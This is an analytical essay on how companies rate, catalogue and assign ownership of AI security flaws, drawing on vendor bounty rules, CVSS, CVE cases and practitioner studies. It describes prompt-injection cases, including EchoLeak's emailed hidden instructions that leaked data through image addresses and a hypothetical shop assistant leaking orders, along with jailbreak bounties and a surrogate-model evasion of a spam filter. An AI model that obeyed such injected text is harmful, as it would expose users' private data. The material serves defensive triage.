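Microsoft rates a flaw that lets an attacker copy a confidential model as more severe than one that lets an attacker reconstruct a confidential record, even though the record may describe a real person. This ranking makes sense for a company whose models are among its main assets, but a hospital using the same scale would probably want to reverse it.

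Many flaws in AI products fit neither category because they are ordinary security flaws. In Microsoft's example, someone steals a model's weights, the numbers that training produced, from a badly configured storage account. The existing category of information disclosure covers that theft. Changing the stored weights is tampering, and making the model respond slowly is denial of service. An analyst should try these older categories first, because when a flaw fits one of them, it is usually obvious who is responsible for fixing it.

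Microsoft doesn't assign severity ratings to harmful content. It decides only whether a report of, for example, hate speech, encouragement of self-harm or unfair treatment is in scope for investigation. It considers how detailed the response was, whether the information was available elsewhere and how the user interacted with the model. The company describes this as an emerging area and invites reports. But the scheme doesn't help a manager with one free engineer choose between a Moderate security flaw and an unrated content problem.

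### What Google pays for

Google began rewarding reports about generative AI in October 2023 and created a separate programme for them two years later. According to Infosecurity Magazine's *Google Launches AI Bug Bounty with $30,000 Top Reward*, the new programme covers an issue if interaction with a language model or another generative system is an integral part of it. This definition excludes a conventional classifier such as the shop's fraud model. Google's *Abuse Vulnerability Reward Program Rules*, in force until the change, were broader on this point and accepted reports of a misclassification that an adversary could reliably trigger in a security control.

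Google's reward for reporting a flaw depends on the type of harm and the product. SecurityWeek's *Google Offers Up to $20,000 in New AI Bug Bounty Program* divides the products into flagship products such as Search, Gemini and the main Workspace applications, standard products such as AI Studio, and the rest. Reporting an attack that changes a victim's account or data earns up to $20,000 for a flagship product and up to $15,000 for a standard one. Reporting an attack that steals sensitive data earns up to $15,000 for either. The limit for the remaining products is $10,000. Bonuses for exceptional reports can raise the top reward to $30,000.

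Google pays much less for reports of flaws that let an attacker steal a model than for flaws that let an attacker steal someone's email. Expert Insights' *Google Launches AI Vulnerability Reward Program With Payouts Up To $30,000* lists a reward of up to $5,000 for model theft, the same as for flaws that help with phishing. Microsoft rates the theft of a confidential model Critical. Bounties also reflect the need to attract researchers, so they are an imperfect guide to how serious Google thinks each flaw is. Still, an analyst who followed Google's priorities would handle some reports very differently from one who followed Microsoft's.

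SecurityWeek reports that prompt injections are out of scope for Google's rewards, although Google does reward reports of data theft and injected text is a common way to steal data. Google probably pays for the result rather than the technique. A report showing only that a model obeyed hidden text concerns content, but if the model then sent out the victim's files, the report concerns data theft. Researchers therefore have good reason to follow Thacker's advice and name the harmful action in the title.

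### Why jailbreaks go to product feedback

Google's *Celebrating One Year of AI Bug Bounties at Alphabet* (2024) gives three reasons for excluding jailbreaks from the company's bug bounty programme. A jailbreak typically affects only the user's own session, which makes its impact hard to assess. It is also hard to tell whether two jailbreaks are the same, which matters because the programme pays only the first person to report a bug. Finally, any model may have infinitely many jailbreaks, so removing them all may be infeasible.

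The point about the user's own session concerns harm and agrees with Microsoft's rule. The problem of duplicates is a reason not to pay for each jailbreak, but it doesn't affect how dangerous a jailbreak is. Google accepted that jailbreaks have real negative effects and said it would fund selected researchers to study them.

Kotsovinos and Flynn (2025), in *How we're securing the AI frontier*, also gave a practical reason for using the in-product feedback button. It records the model version and the user's context, which Google's AI safety teams need to diagnose the behaviour. The remedy they describe is long-term safety training across the whole model. Google has thus made the people who train its models responsible for these flaws, and it uses the reporting channel to direct reports to them. This is reasonable when a model can be prompted to write insults, but it would be a mistake when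 a report that looks like a jailbreak describes a way into someone else's data. A company that copies the arrangement therefore needs someone reviewing the feedback who can recognize an attack and pass it back.

OpenAI and Anthropic have offered to pay for a narrow kind of jailbreak. OpenAI's general bounty programme excluded the content of model responses when it opened in 2023. In August 2024, Anthropic offered up to $15,000 for universal jailbreaks in high-risk areas such as chemical and biological weapons. In July 2025, OpenAI separately offered $25,000 for the first universal jailbreak that made its ChatGPT agent answer all ten questions in a set about biological and chemical dangers.

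OpenAI's contest avoids most of the difficulties that Google described. The ten questions define success, and only the first winner receives the main prize, so nobody has to compare hundreds of similar entries. The impact is also easier to judge, because an answer about weapons could harm other people even if it appears only in the attacker's own session. The method wouldn't work for outputs that don't pose that risk, such as rude poems.

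### Reports that staff cannot reproduce

Both kinds of programme depend on someone repeating the attack. In its programme's first year, Google received over 140 reports about generative AI, and about one in six led a product team to add a mitigation, similar to the rate in its wider programme. But Google found that even a well-written report with a clear video was sometimes not enough to reproduce the behaviour. Closely related models respond differently, and further tuning can make a flaw disappear and come back. When an attempt fails, staff can't tell whether they made a mistake, the report is wrong, or the behaviour happens about once in a hundred tries.

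An analyst could easily reject a valid report of the shop's leak. If each attempt succeeds 6 per cent of the time, ten independent attempts have about a 54 per cent chance of all failing. To be fairly sure of seeing the leak, the analyst has to try about as many times as an attacker would. A triage rule that lets analysts close a report after a handful of failures will discard reports of many real attacks on learned components.

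The volume of reports leaves little time to test each one repeatedly. Google's *Expanding Transparency* says that the company now receives 15 times as many duplicate reports as in 2023 and that the average report is three times as long, as researchers use AI agents to find flaws and write them up. A practical answer is to require reporters to state the number of attempts and successes, the model version, and the exact input, and to automate the repeated tests.

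### Where the standard score fits

The non-profit Forum of Incident Response and Security Teams maintains the Common Vulnerability Scoring System (CVSS), which many organizations use to rate vulnerabilities. CVSS gives each flaw a score from 0 to 10 based on how easily an attacker can exploit it and how much it harms confidentiality, integrity and availability.

The latest version is 4.0, but version 3.1 is easier to work through by hand. When an attack harms only the component that contains the flaw, the base score is the sum of two parts, capped at 10 and rounded up to one decimal place:

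- impact = 6.42 × [1 − (1 − C)(1 − I)(1 − A)]
- exploitability = 8.22 × AV × AC × PR × UI

C, I and A stand for the loss of confidentiality, integrity and availability. Each is 0.56 for a high loss, 0.22 for a low one and 0 for none. The other letters stand for the route of the attack, its complexity, the privileges it requires and whether a user must take part.

The shop's leak exposes other people's orders and does nothing else, so C is 0.56 and the impact is 3.60. The attacker works over the network (0.85) and needs neither privileges (0.85) nor help from the victim (0.85). If the analyst calls the complexity low (0.77), exploitability is 3.89 and the score is 7.5 (High). If the analyst calls the complexity high (0.44), exploitability falls to 2.22 and the score to 5.9 (Medium).

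The analyst could defend rating the attack complexity as either high or low. CVSS treats complexity as high when success depends on conditions outside the attacker's control, and the attacker doesn't control the randomness in the model's replies. But sending another 50 emails takes almost no effort. Low seems the better rating, because the attacker can expect to succeed within minutes. CVSS has no field for an attack success rate, so the analyst should write the rate beside the score.

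Barlow (2026), in *Beyond CVSS*, uses nearly the same case as an example of a flaw that CVSS can handle. In her version, an injected prompt makes a customer-service chatbot look up another customer's order. Her counterexample is a model that produces hateful language on demand. No data has leaked and no service has stopped, so C, I and A are all 0 in the formula, and the standard then sets the whole score to 0 however easy the attack is. The harm depends on who reads the text. Hateful language in the marketing of a children's book is a much bigger problem than the same words on an internal page.

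Barlow recommends a severity table that each customer designs around its own worst cases. It would rate the category of harm, the audience and the exposure, and would score a repeatable harmful result above a clever technique. She writes for Intigriti, a bounty platform that sells help with such tables, but her argument holds regardless of that commercial interest. The drawback is losing the ability to compare scores between companies, which was the main attraction of a common standard.

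### A study of scores for 56 attacks

Some experimental evidence suggests that standard scores distinguish poorly between attacks on language models. Mansour Bahar and Wazan (2024), in *On the Validity of Traditional Vulnerability Scoring Systems for Adversarial Attacks*, collected eight attacks of each of seven types, including jailbreaks, prompt injection, model extraction and poisoning. They rated all 56 under four schemes, including CVSS. Three language models, GPT-4o, Llama 3.2 and Perplexity, chose a value for every factor, and the researchers averaged the values and reviewed the reasoning.

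They then measured how much each factor varied across the attacks. For numerical factors they used the coefficient of variation, which is the standard deviation divided by the mean, and for factors with named levels they used entropy, which measures how evenly the ratings spread over the levels. The scores varied little, and they concluded that many of the factors, particularly the rigid ones in CVSS, are inadequate for such attacks. Schemes with more general factors separated the attacks somewhat better.

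The design leaves other explanations open. Averaging three raters' scores and rounding the result hides some differences. The models may also have given cautious, similar answers to unfamiliar cases. Mansour Bahar and Wazan checked the method on nine software vulnerabilities, and the models matched the published CVSS factors exactly in seven of them. But those vulnerabilities date from 2014 to 2019, so the models' training data may well have included the published ratings.

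A more basic difficulty is that a research attack isn't tied to a deployed system. The impact of a prompt injection depends on what the application lets the model reach, so anyone rating the technique alone has to guess. We would then expect scores to vary little, even under a good scheme. The study is therefore a reason not to score attack techniques in the abstract, but it is weaker evidence about scoring a particular leak in a particular product.

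### What a CVE identifier would change

A severity rating helps a company prioritize its own work, but outsiders depend more on the CVE identifier. Spring and colleagues explain that the US National Vulnerability Database accepts only entries that have one. Federal rules require civilian agencies to patch all known vulnerabilities, which people usually take to mean those in that database. Commercial scanning products also rely on the identifiers. If a flaw doesn't have one, the people who run the affected system may never hear of it, even if researchers know all about it.

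"On managing vulnerabilities in AI/ML systems" (2020) considers what would follow if flaws in machine learning received Common Vulnerabilities and Exposures (CVE) identifiers. The written rules for assigning them would not have to change. A trained model is fairly clearly a product, so a flaw in one could have a CVE entry, as a flaw in a web server does. An entry could also name a learning algorithm, the procedure that produces a model, and would then probably apply to systems that use the algorithm.

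The first problem with listing learning algorithms in the catalogue is the assumption that somebody can fix each entry. An entry for a communications protocol makes clear that the protocol's designers must repair it. But no one knew how to prevent attacks on learning algorithms in principle, and researchers had quickly shown most published defences to be inadequate. An entry for an algorithm would therefore identify a responsible party who had no fix to release. There would also be many more candidates for entries, since one tracker had counted over 1,900 papers on attacks and defences since 2014.

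The CVE rules also forbid giving a vulnerability its own identifier if nobody can fix it independently of another. This is sensible for applications built on language models. Thacker's image flaw and email flaw could each have an identifier because developers can repair them separately, but two wordings of the same injected instruction could not have separate identifiers.

The Common Weakness Enumeration (CWE) is a better place to record the general weakness, because it lists types of weakness, while a CVE entry records a specific case in a product. When Spring and colleagues wrote, CWE had one entry about attacks on learned components, CWE-1039, which covers recognition systems that handle altered inputs badly. They compared the catalogue with a list of 11 ways to attack machine learning and suggested that at least ten more entries were missing.

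### Which flaws received one

The CERT Coordination Center published a note in 2020 on classifiers trained by gradient descent, a method that repeatedly adjusts a model's numbers a little to reduce its error. Attackers can make such classifiers give arbitrary wrong answers. The centre numbered the note VU#425163, but Spring and colleagues observe that it lists no CVE identifier. Developers use gradient descent throughout machine learning, so no vendor could issue a corrected version of it.

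Proofpoint's email filter did receive an identifier, CVE-2019-20634. The filter wrote its scores into the headers of the messages it processed. Two security researchers, Will Pearce and Nick Landers, collected these scores, trained a copy of the filter's model on them and used the copy to learn which wordings the real filter would score favourably. Marshall and colleagues had warned in 2019 that a stolen copy of a spam or malware detector helps an attacker evade the original.

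Each team is responsible for part of the Proofpoint flaw. Removing the scores from the headers is an ordinary repair that a programmer can make and a tester can confirm. The model's susceptibility to well-chosen words is an error rate, and it remains after the scores are removed. The catalogue entry describes both parts together, so anyone who sees it marked as resolved should ask which part the vendor fixed.

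EchoLeak, CVE-2025-32711, is closer to the shop's case. Researchers at Aim Labs found that an attacker could email hidden instructions to a user of Microsoft 365 Copilot. When the user later asked a question, Copilot could retrieve the email, follow the instructions and leak private data through the address of an image, as in Thacker's example. The user didn't have to click anything. Microsoft rated the flaw Critical, with a CVSS score of 9.3, and fixed it on its own servers in 2025.

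Copilot is a cloud service, so customers had nothing to install and could not use the identifier to find a patch, as they would for a web server. The identifier did create a public record of the flaw, so customers can ask whether anyone exploited the flaw and other developers can check for the same attack route.

These cases suggest that it is easier to get an identifier for a specific route to harm in a named product than for a weakness shared by a whole technology. The pattern is not reliable, since the bypass of Cylance's malware detector was a demonstrated method against a named product and received only a CERT note. The lack of an identifier is therefore weak evidence that a learned component has no known flaws.

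Vendors can also publish reports themselves. Google will automatically disclose reports submitted to its main bounty programme from 1 December 2026 if they earn $10,000 or more. It will publish them at least 30 days after the fix. The announcement does not mention the separate AI programme, and the threshold would in any case exclude a model-theft report that earns $5,000.

### The shop's leak under two vendors' rules

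Under Microsoft's scale, the leak is Critical because an attacker can use injected text to take another person's data without the victim clicking anything or even being online. The analyst could get a lower rating by choosing a different row. If the hidden text made the assistant repeat something another customer had written to it, the analyst might file the flaw as the extraction of a user's input, which is Important at most. The analyst should choose the row that matches the worst thing the attacker can do, which here is to have any order fetched.

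Under Google's rules, the leak counts as theft of sensitive data. A report of it would earn up to $15,000 in a flagship or standard product and up to $10,000 elsewhere. Google reserves its top reward for attacks that change a victim's account or data. If the hidden text could also cancel an order or redirect a parcel, Google would move the report up a category, while Microsoft's rating would stay at Critical.

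The two results differ because Microsoft's rating depends on how little the victim has to do, whereas Google's depends on which product is affected and whether the attacker can alter something. The shop has only one assistant, so a ranking of products doesn't help it. It should use the Critical rating for the leak and treat any attack that changes orders as equally urgent. The CVSS score of 7.5 is lower because the attack doesn't affect integrity or availability, but that doesn't reduce the harm to customers whose addresses leak.

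Google would send the obscene poem to product feedback. Microsoft would treat it as a content issue without a severity, and probably as out of scope, since the customer saw only what they asked for. Microsoft also gives no severity to the biased fraud classifier, because it treats fairness as a content category, and the classifier falls outside Google's definition of an AI issue. The shop therefore can't use either vendor's scale to decide how quickly to act on a model that delays honest customers' orders. It has to set the severity itself, based on how many people are affected and how much the delay harms them.

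The leak probably won't receive a CVE identifier, because only the shop runs the assistant. That would change if the shop sold the software to other shops. For now, the shop has to record the flaw in its own register. An entry for a learned component needs more detail than one for a web page, including the model version and settings, the standing instructions, the exact emails, the number of attempts and successes, and the rating with the reason for it. The entry should list the missing limit on order lookups and the model's tendency to follow hidden text as separate items. The developers can close the first when the access check works. The second stays open for as long as the shop uses the model, and should name someone who will review it again.

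## What studies found about who defends models in companies

The shop's register entry for the model's tendency to follow hidden text needs to name the person responsible for it. In studies published between 2020 and 2023, several research groups asked people who build or protect machine-learning components how they dealt with attacks. Many could not say who was responsible for defending a model, or thought someone else was.

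The evidence in these studies dates from before companies commonly used language-model agents, which read untrusted text and act on it through tools such as email, so we can't use it to estimate how many companies have the problem in 2026. The studies are still useful because they explain how a defence ends up without an owner, and most of the causes they describe have little to do with the type of model.

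### Interviews with 21 practitioners

For *Security is not my field, I'm a stats guy* (2023), Mink, Kaur and colleagues interviewed 21 people, mostly data scientists and data engineers, who worked on projects such as sales forecasts, speech recognition and product recommendations for banks. They recruited participants on Upwork, a site where freelancers look for work, and paid each $89. They did not mention security in the job offer, to avoid attracting only people who already cared about it. The interviewers asked first about the participants' projects, then about security in general, and finally about adversarial machine learning, the study of attacks on learned components and defences against them.

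Nearly half of the participants did not know of the field, and only one had ever implemented a defence. None monitored their models for attacks. One participant said a dedicated team was responsible for defending models.

The researchers looked for reasons for inaction and did not try to measure how common each reason was, which would have needed a larger sample. Even if the 21 had been a random sample, finding nobody who monitored for attacks would be compatible with a true share of up to about 13 per cent. The sample was not random, since freelancers on Upwork tend to be young and male. They may also know less than long-standing employees about who does what in a company.

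Mink and colleagues identify three kinds of barriers to defending models. Practitioners had little exposure to machine-learning security, could not assess the risk to their own systems, and worked in companies that made defences hard to implement.

### Why practitioners did not see a security problem

The participants mostly learned what their work required. Clients and managers set those requirements but rarely knew about attacks on models, so they didn't ask for defences. Compliance courses taught people to protect their passwords and recognize phishing. Three participants had come across adversarial machine learning at university. Each could name at least one threat, but none could describe a concrete defence.

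Several participants assumed that security had nothing to do with their models. They knew that a company must not leak its customers' data but had not considered that a trained model could leak it too.

The second barrier, risk assessment, arose because practitioners tested their models for accuracy and not for resistance to attack. One participant went further and offered colleagues a treat if they could find an input that broke the model. This may well reveal some weaknesses but is unlikely to reveal those that attackers find by calculation. Only one of the 21 participants reported testing a model for such attacks before anyone had raised a problem.

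Some participants had heard of the attacks but misjudged them. One thought an attacker would have to break into the company's internal systems to carry out an evasion attack. But the company already let outsiders query its models over the internet, and that access was probably enough.

Another participant built models from sensitive financial data and was not worried about attacks, because they expected the security team to stop an attacker before the attack reached the models. But the company's clients were allowed to query the models, and a dishonest client might work out some of the training data from the answers. The participant had in effect left the defence to a team that had probably never heard of this problem and whose usual controls do not stop authorised users.

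### How a defence ends up without an owner

The third barrier bears most directly on ownership. Different teams often collect the data, train the model and run it, and an attack can enter at one stage and cause harm at another. For example, the team that collects the data or the one that trains the model has to stop a backdoor attack, but the wrong outputs appear only once the model is in use.

Participants who worked at one stage usually knew little about the other stages. "We also don't know what other teams are doing," one said. A data scientist described receiving data from the client and simply training on it. Several participants considered such data internal and therefore safe, although they did not know whether anyone had checked it.

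ML practitioners were often just as cut off from the security team. The participant who relied on that team to stop attackers had never worked on a project with it.

When the interviewers asked who should defend the models, the participants named security programmers, web developers, IT staff and the owner of the company. One participant, who thought it was the security programmer's job, said, "It's not my problem, actually." These participants did the tasks their companies had assigned them, which did not include defending the models, so their answers are not necessarily a sign of carelessness.

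A few participants did more than they had to. One removed private information from a dataset without being asked, because it seemed like the right thing to do. A company can't rely on this, since the protection may disappear when that person moves to another project.

Participants who liked the idea of a defence still struggled to get one built. Projects were too short to leave time for it, and one participant estimated that hiring enough specialists would cost millions of dollars a year. Some defences also make a model less accurate. One participant, discussing a bank's models, said the bank would not accept a loss of accuracy, so the security staff would have to adapt. Another thought customers would accept less accuracy if an attack could otherwise ruin the project. Either could be right about a given system, but someone needs the authority to decide, and most of these companies had apparently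 not given it to anyone.

Several toolkits for testing and defending models already existed, but none of the participants knew of one. They said they would look for defences in the software libraries and cloud platforms they already used. *Lessons from Penetration Tests on Large-Scale Agent Systems* (2026) similarly calls for ready-made protections for today's agents, such as isolated environments that a developer can add with a simple command, so that developers don't have to become experts in prompt injection.

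Mink and colleagues recommend that companies place security advocates in ML teams, create specialist roles if they can afford them, and always assign responsibility clearly.

### What security staff expected

Mink and colleagues heard only from the ML side. For an earlier study, *Adversarial Machine Learning - Industry Perspectives* (2020), Kumar, Nyström and colleagues at Microsoft interviewed both the developer in charge of building models and the person responsible for securing the infrastructure at each of 28 organizations. In some of the smaller organizations, one person did both jobs.

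All 28 organizations said the security of their AI systems mattered to their business. Three said they were securing those systems, 22 said they were not, and three government bodies gave no satisfactory answer. Six organizations, all large or governmental, were ready to assign staff to the problem. One security analyst worried mainly about targeted phishing and malware, and said attacks on models looked "futuristic".

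Many security analysts assumed that popular machine-learning libraries such as TensorFlow and PyTorch were already secure against these attacks, because they were used to large companies testing ordinary software libraries before releasing them. Some organizations that rented machine learning as an online service expected the provider to have made the models robust.

Together, the two studies suggest that responsibility for a model's security could be assigned to people far removed from running it. Some ML practitioners thought the security team was responsible, and some security analysts thought the makers of the libraries were. The researchers interviewed different companies, so the studies don't establish that both beliefs existed in the same one. If they did, each team could believe in good faith that someone else had dealt with the flaws. At the shop, the ML engineer could think the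 security team was responsible, while the analyst thought the model's supplier was.

The sample contained no start-ups, and most of the organizations worked in fields that take security seriously, such as cybersecurity, health care and finance. They were probably better prepared than the average company, so the study probably didn't overstate how unprepared companies were at the time. The exact figures are less reliable. The number of organizations that lacked the right tools is given as 25 of 28 in the introduction but 22 of 25 in the findings. The interviewers also asked each organization to pick the one attack that would affect it most, but the published answers add up to 29, which is more than the number of organizations.

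### Single models or whole workflows

For *Industrial practitioners' mental models of adversarial machine learning* (2022), Bieringer, Grosse and colleagues interviewed 15 people at European companies with fewer than 200 employees and asked them to draw their projects, then mark where an attack could happen. Academic research on attacks usually considers one model in isolation, but most of these practitioners described a sequence of steps. Six described several uses of machine learning or several sequences, and five included the larger system around the model.

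This seems to contradict Mink and colleagues' finding that practitioners lacked a view of the whole process. The difference may come largely from who took part. Four of the 15 participants worked in companies with fewer than ten employees, and eight were managers. People in such positions almost inevitably know how the data arrives and where the model's output goes. The task also encouraged broad descriptions, because the interviewers asked explicitly about the steps before and after training.

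People who knew the whole workflow did not always take responsibility for defending it. Four of the 15 participants said that attacks on models were someone else's concern, such as another team's or the client's. Seven doubted that an attacker would have the motive or the ability.

The participants also tended to confuse attacks on models with ordinary break-ins. When the interviewers raised evasion, one participant said the attacker would need to know which keys the company used. That would be true of someone breaking into a server, but sending a model a doctored image requires no key. An ML engineer who makes this mistake will assume that the security team is handling the problem.

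Bieringer and colleagues hoped to include two large multinational companies, but both refused after assessing the risk of taking part. The 15 interviews therefore provide little evidence about large companies, where teams are likely to be most separated.

### How many practitioners had defences

The interview studies also appear to disagree about how common defences were.

| Study | What the researchers counted | Result |
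|---|---|---|
| Kumar and colleagues | Organizations that said they secured their machine-learning systems | 3 of 25 |
| Mink and colleagues | Practitioners who had implemented a defence against attacks on models | 1 of 21 |
| Bieringer and colleagues | Practitioners who mentioned any technique that makes such attacks harder | 8 of 15 |

The last figure is much higher because Bieringer and colleagues included techniques that people used for reasons other than security. Some participants had a person check the data or the results, and others retrained their models regularly. Most did this to improve the product and often didn't know it could also hinder an attacker.

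Such accidental defences provide some protection, but nobody is responsible for maintaining them as defences. An engineer might remove the human check to save money, and nobody would object on security grounds because nobody had recorded it as a security measure. Someone judging whether a company defends its models should therefore ask both whether each measure exists and why.

Grosse, Bieringer and colleagues (2022) surveyed 139 people for *Machine Learning Security in Industry*. They counted how many general measures each organization had, such as documentation, plans for failing safely and procedures for responding to incidents. Organizations had more of these measures if they had experienced an attack, if the respondent thought one was likely, or if they had used machine learning for longer. Organization size made no significant difference.

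Some free-text answers show disagreement over what counts as a security issue, which can leave a flaw without an owner. Six respondents considered evasion relevant but not a security issue. One of them suggested that the model might have fitted its training examples too closely, which is a standard problem for an ML team. A respondent who thinks this way would have no reason to tell the security team about an attack.

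The sample is larger than those in the interview studies, but it was largely self-selected. The researchers wrote to people they knew and to members of online communities, including one devoted to a toolkit for defending models. Nine people looked at the questionnaire and declined because they knew too little about the subject or thought it irrelevant to them. For both reasons, the respondents probably seem better informed than practitioners in general. As many as 35 of the respondents were academics without industry experience, which may have lowered the number of attacks reported.

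### Whether it was reasonable to do little

A manager from that period could argue that the companies were right not to spend money on defending their models. Attackers mostly used phishing and malware, so a company with a limited budget would protect itself against those first.

In a survey by Grosse and colleagues, about 17 per cent of respondents said that someone had got around one of their AI systems, but only five described anything the researchers could identify as an attack on machine learning. Two of those five reported image-recognition errors in autonomous vehicles and doubted that anyone had caused them on purpose. In the clearest case, workers who labelled training data delayed or sabotaged the labelling because they feared that automation would replace them.

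Many respondents also had a sensible reason for dismissing particular attacks. They most often considered poisoning or evasion irrelevant because outsiders could not get at the necessary data. A model that only reads the company's own sales figures, for example, does not need an expensive defence against altered inputs. *Towards more Practical Threat Models in Artificial Intelligence Security* (2023) likewise suggests that practitioners may have worried little because companies gave outsiders little access to their models.

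The small number of recorded attacks is weak evidence that attacks were rare. None of the practitioners Mink and colleagues interviewed was looking for them, and a successful evasion attack may look like an ordinary mistake. Organizations that had experienced attacks also had more defensive measures. They may have been responding to a real threat, but it is equally possible that organizations with a procedure for investigating incidents noticed more of them. Bieringer, McGregor and colleagues (2024) found in *Practice-Informed, Practice-Ready* that the reporting of AI security incidents still lacked practical standards.

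Some attacks were serious even then. Mink and colleagues cite a case in which criminals fooled face recognition at Ant Group, a Chinese financial company, to impersonate victims. A participant in Bieringer and colleagues' study reported that common criminals were exploiting gaps in AI systems to commit partly automated fraud, probably without knowing that researchers had a name for this kind of attack.

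How a company came to do nothing also matters. If someone with authority had noted that outsiders could not reach the sales-forecasting model and recorded a decision to leave it undefended, that would have been risk acceptance, and probably a good decision. The practitioner who thought that an evasion attack required a break-in made no such decision, because they did not know the risk existed. Mink and colleagues found much more of this ignorance than of deliberate acceptance. Low spending may have been right for many companies, but they still needed to decide who should check whether it remained right.

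The reply is much weaker for a system like the shop's assistant. The shop can't argue that outsiders lack access, because anyone with an email account can send text to the model. Attackers have also become more active. Microsoft has found many real attempts to plant preferences in AI assistants. A company that reasonably ignored attacks on an internal model in 2020 would need a new justification after connecting a language model to its customers' orders.

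### What newer studies add

Kakkad, Chung and colleagues (2026), in *Comparative Insights on Adversarial Machine Learning from Industry and Academia*, surveyed 12 professionals about attacks on models and separately tested training exercises on 15 students. The paper appeared in February 2026, but the researchers recruited some of the professionals at a conference in 2023, so the survey is not a reliable description of companies today.

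Professionals who had studied or worked in security were more likely to be concerned about attacks. The researchers found no significant link between concern and a background in machine learning, which would fit the earlier finding that ML practitioners rarely learn about the subject. But only two of the 12 had not worked in machine learning, so the comparison could easily have missed a real effect. About two-thirds of the professionals expected security measures to affect a model's accuracy, a concern some participants in the study by Mink and colleagues had also raised. The results don't cover who was responsible for the defences.

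*From Chasing Ghosts to Missed Attacks* (2026) covers how staff in security operations centres, who watch for and respond to attacks, view the use of language models in their work. Security teams therefore now have machine-learning components of their own to look after.

None of the studies described here measures who defends language-model agents in companies, so a manager shouldn't assume that the proportions found in 2020 or 2023 still hold. A manager can more easily check one company by asking three groups separately who would have to act if a stranger's email made the assistant leak an order: the ML team, the security team and the people who deal with the supplier. If they give different names, or all name someone who doesn't know the job exists, the company has the same problem as those in the older studies.

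## Assigning an owner to each defence

Asking again who owns the defence probably won't help if the shop's ML team, its security team and the people who deal with the supplier each name somebody else. The word "owner" covers several jobs, and each team can truthfully say that one of them isn't theirs. The ML engineer can't change which orders the assistant may look up, the security analyst can't change how the model responds to hidden text, and neither has the authority to decide that the assistant should keep running while it leaks.

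### Four duties behind the word "owner"

Somebody has to accept the risk by deciding that the company will run the system despite its remaining flaws. This person needs the power to switch the system off, or they have no real choice. Somebody has to build each control (any measure that prevents, limits or detects an attack) and keep it working as the system changes. Somebody other than the builder has to test the control by attacking it. When the control fails, somebody has to respond, possibly at night, by containing the damage and telling the builder what went wrong.

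Companies often divide work with a RACI matrix, a table that lists who is responsible for doing each task, who is accountable for the result, whom to consult and whom to inform. *AI Organizational Responsibilities* (Huang and Huang, 2024), a working draft for the industry body Cloud Security Alliance, assigns these roles for more than 30 AI security tasks. The format has no column for an independent checker, so in the draft the AI development team verifies its own new models, including their resistance to attack, and the security team only advises.

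The draft also spreads accountability widely. The chief risk officer is accountable for assessing a model's risks, the chief AI officer for approving it, the head of AI operations for monitoring it, and the chief information security officer (CISO) for repairing its vulnerabilities. A flaw like the shop's leak involves all four tasks, so four executives are accountable for it.

Banks have more experience separating these duties. Guidelines from the OCC (2023), which regulates national banks in the United States, set out different roles for front-line units, independent risk management and internal audit at certain large banks. People in finance call this the three lines model. The business unit that takes a risk owns it, a second group oversees the unit, and auditors examine both.

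The European Commission's *Safety & Security Chapter*, part of a voluntary code of practice for developers of the most advanced AI models, introduces a similar separation. Signatories commit to having one party support and monitor the management of severe risks and another assure the board that it is adequate. They also commit to describing in writing how they allocate responsibility. The lead drafters assumed that only about 5 to 15 companies would have such obligations, and the code concerns much larger dangers than a leaked order. Still, a smaller company can also have one party run a defence and another vouch for it.

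### The case for involving other engineers

When the ML team and the security team argue over who is responsible for a defence, they can overlook the people best able to build it. Gupta and Dasgupta (2021), in *Who is Responsible for Adversarial Defense?*, argued that defending models also requires other engineering roles. Earlier work on running models in production had named developers, programme managers and support engineers but said little about attacks. Gupta and Dasgupta followed an input through a deployed system and, for each point where an attacker could interfere, identified a defence and a profession.

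| Where the attacker interferes | Defence | Who provides it |
|---|---|---|
| The input, such as an altered road sign | Processing the input before the model receives it | System and software developers |
| A sensor, for instance with a sticker on a camera lens | Testing and reliability work | Operations engineers |
| The connection to and from the model | Network defences and cryptography | Network and IT security staff |
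| The server's operating system | Intrusion detection and access control | Network and IT security staff |
| The model's structure, before installation | Formal methods, which check a design mathematically | Data and ML scientists |
| The model's answers, which the attacker collects to learn its weaknesses | Regularly updating the model | Data and ML scientists, with network staff |

They mainly argue that the defences require different kinds of access. Adversarial training, which adds examples of attacks to the training data, requires retraining the model, so data scientists are responsible for it. A system engineer can simplify inputs while the model is running. An attacker who controls the server can change the model's answer directly, which is easier than subtly altering an image. Ordinary intrusion detection matters more against such an attacker than any defence inside the model.

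Gupta and Dasgupta based their allocation on published research and did not test it in a company. They also concluded that attacks on models did not yet justify much spending beyond standard security. That conclusion was easier to defend in 2021 than it is now for an assistant that reads strangers' email. Their table has no row for the tools a model can use, and the shop's most serious fault is a missing limit on one of those tools. The shop can apply their method by adding a row for order lookups and assigning it to the developers who wrote the software around the model.

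### What happens when one group owns everything

Many companies will prefer to give every defence to one team rather than divide them among professions, and the security team is an obvious candidate because it already receives reports of attacks. Its members can change access rules, block senders and search logs for signs of an attack. But they usually can't see the training data or the ML team's test results, so they can't tell whether a change that stops an attack also makes the system's replies worse. Security and ML staff also share little training and use different terms, according to slides for NIST's *Cyber AI Profile*, a guidance project at the US standards institute.

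Huang and Huang assign repairs to IT operations staff, make the CISO accountable for them, and have the ML team advise. That works well for an outdated software library. But if the flaw is a model's tendency to follow instructions in hidden text, IT operations staff can't repair it, and the ML team, which might be able to reduce it, has no duty to try. The security team will probably put a filter in front of the model and close the report.

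An ML team can change the training data, the model or its instructions, and the tests that decide when a new version goes live. *The Spherical Cow of ML Security*, an opinion post from the AI security community AI Village, cites Gmail's spam team as an internal team that often keeps to strict standards. The team exists because of spammers, its whole job is to maintain the filter's performance, and senior managers watch the results closely. The shop's ML team, by contrast, is there to produce good replies, and it doesn't see which privileges the surrounding software gives the model.

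An ML team that owns the whole risk is likely to overlook attacks that barely affect its overall score. AI Village describes a malware detector that catches 99.995 per cent of all malware but only 99.0 per cent of ransomware, which locks a victim's files and demands payment. It would miss ransomware 200 times as often as malware in general, so customers who bought it to stop ransomware might find it useless.

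The product owner, the manager who decides what a product does and how to spend its budget, can make changes that neither team can. At the shop this is the head of customer service, who could delay a launch, pay for an access check or have staff approve every reply. This manager needs help to judge how likely an attack is, and benefits from keeping the product running. The arrangement fails when the manager approves whatever keeps the launch on schedule. Banks face the same conflict of interest in their front-line units, which is a good reason to have the second and third lines.

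A dedicated AI security team combines the two kinds of expertise. It can build tests and filters that every product uses, and it can recognize a flaw that would puzzle either of the other teams. But it knows less about each product than the people who work on that product, and it often can't change their code. The interviews by Mink and colleagues suggest that at least one company had such a team by 2023, but they don't show how well it worked.

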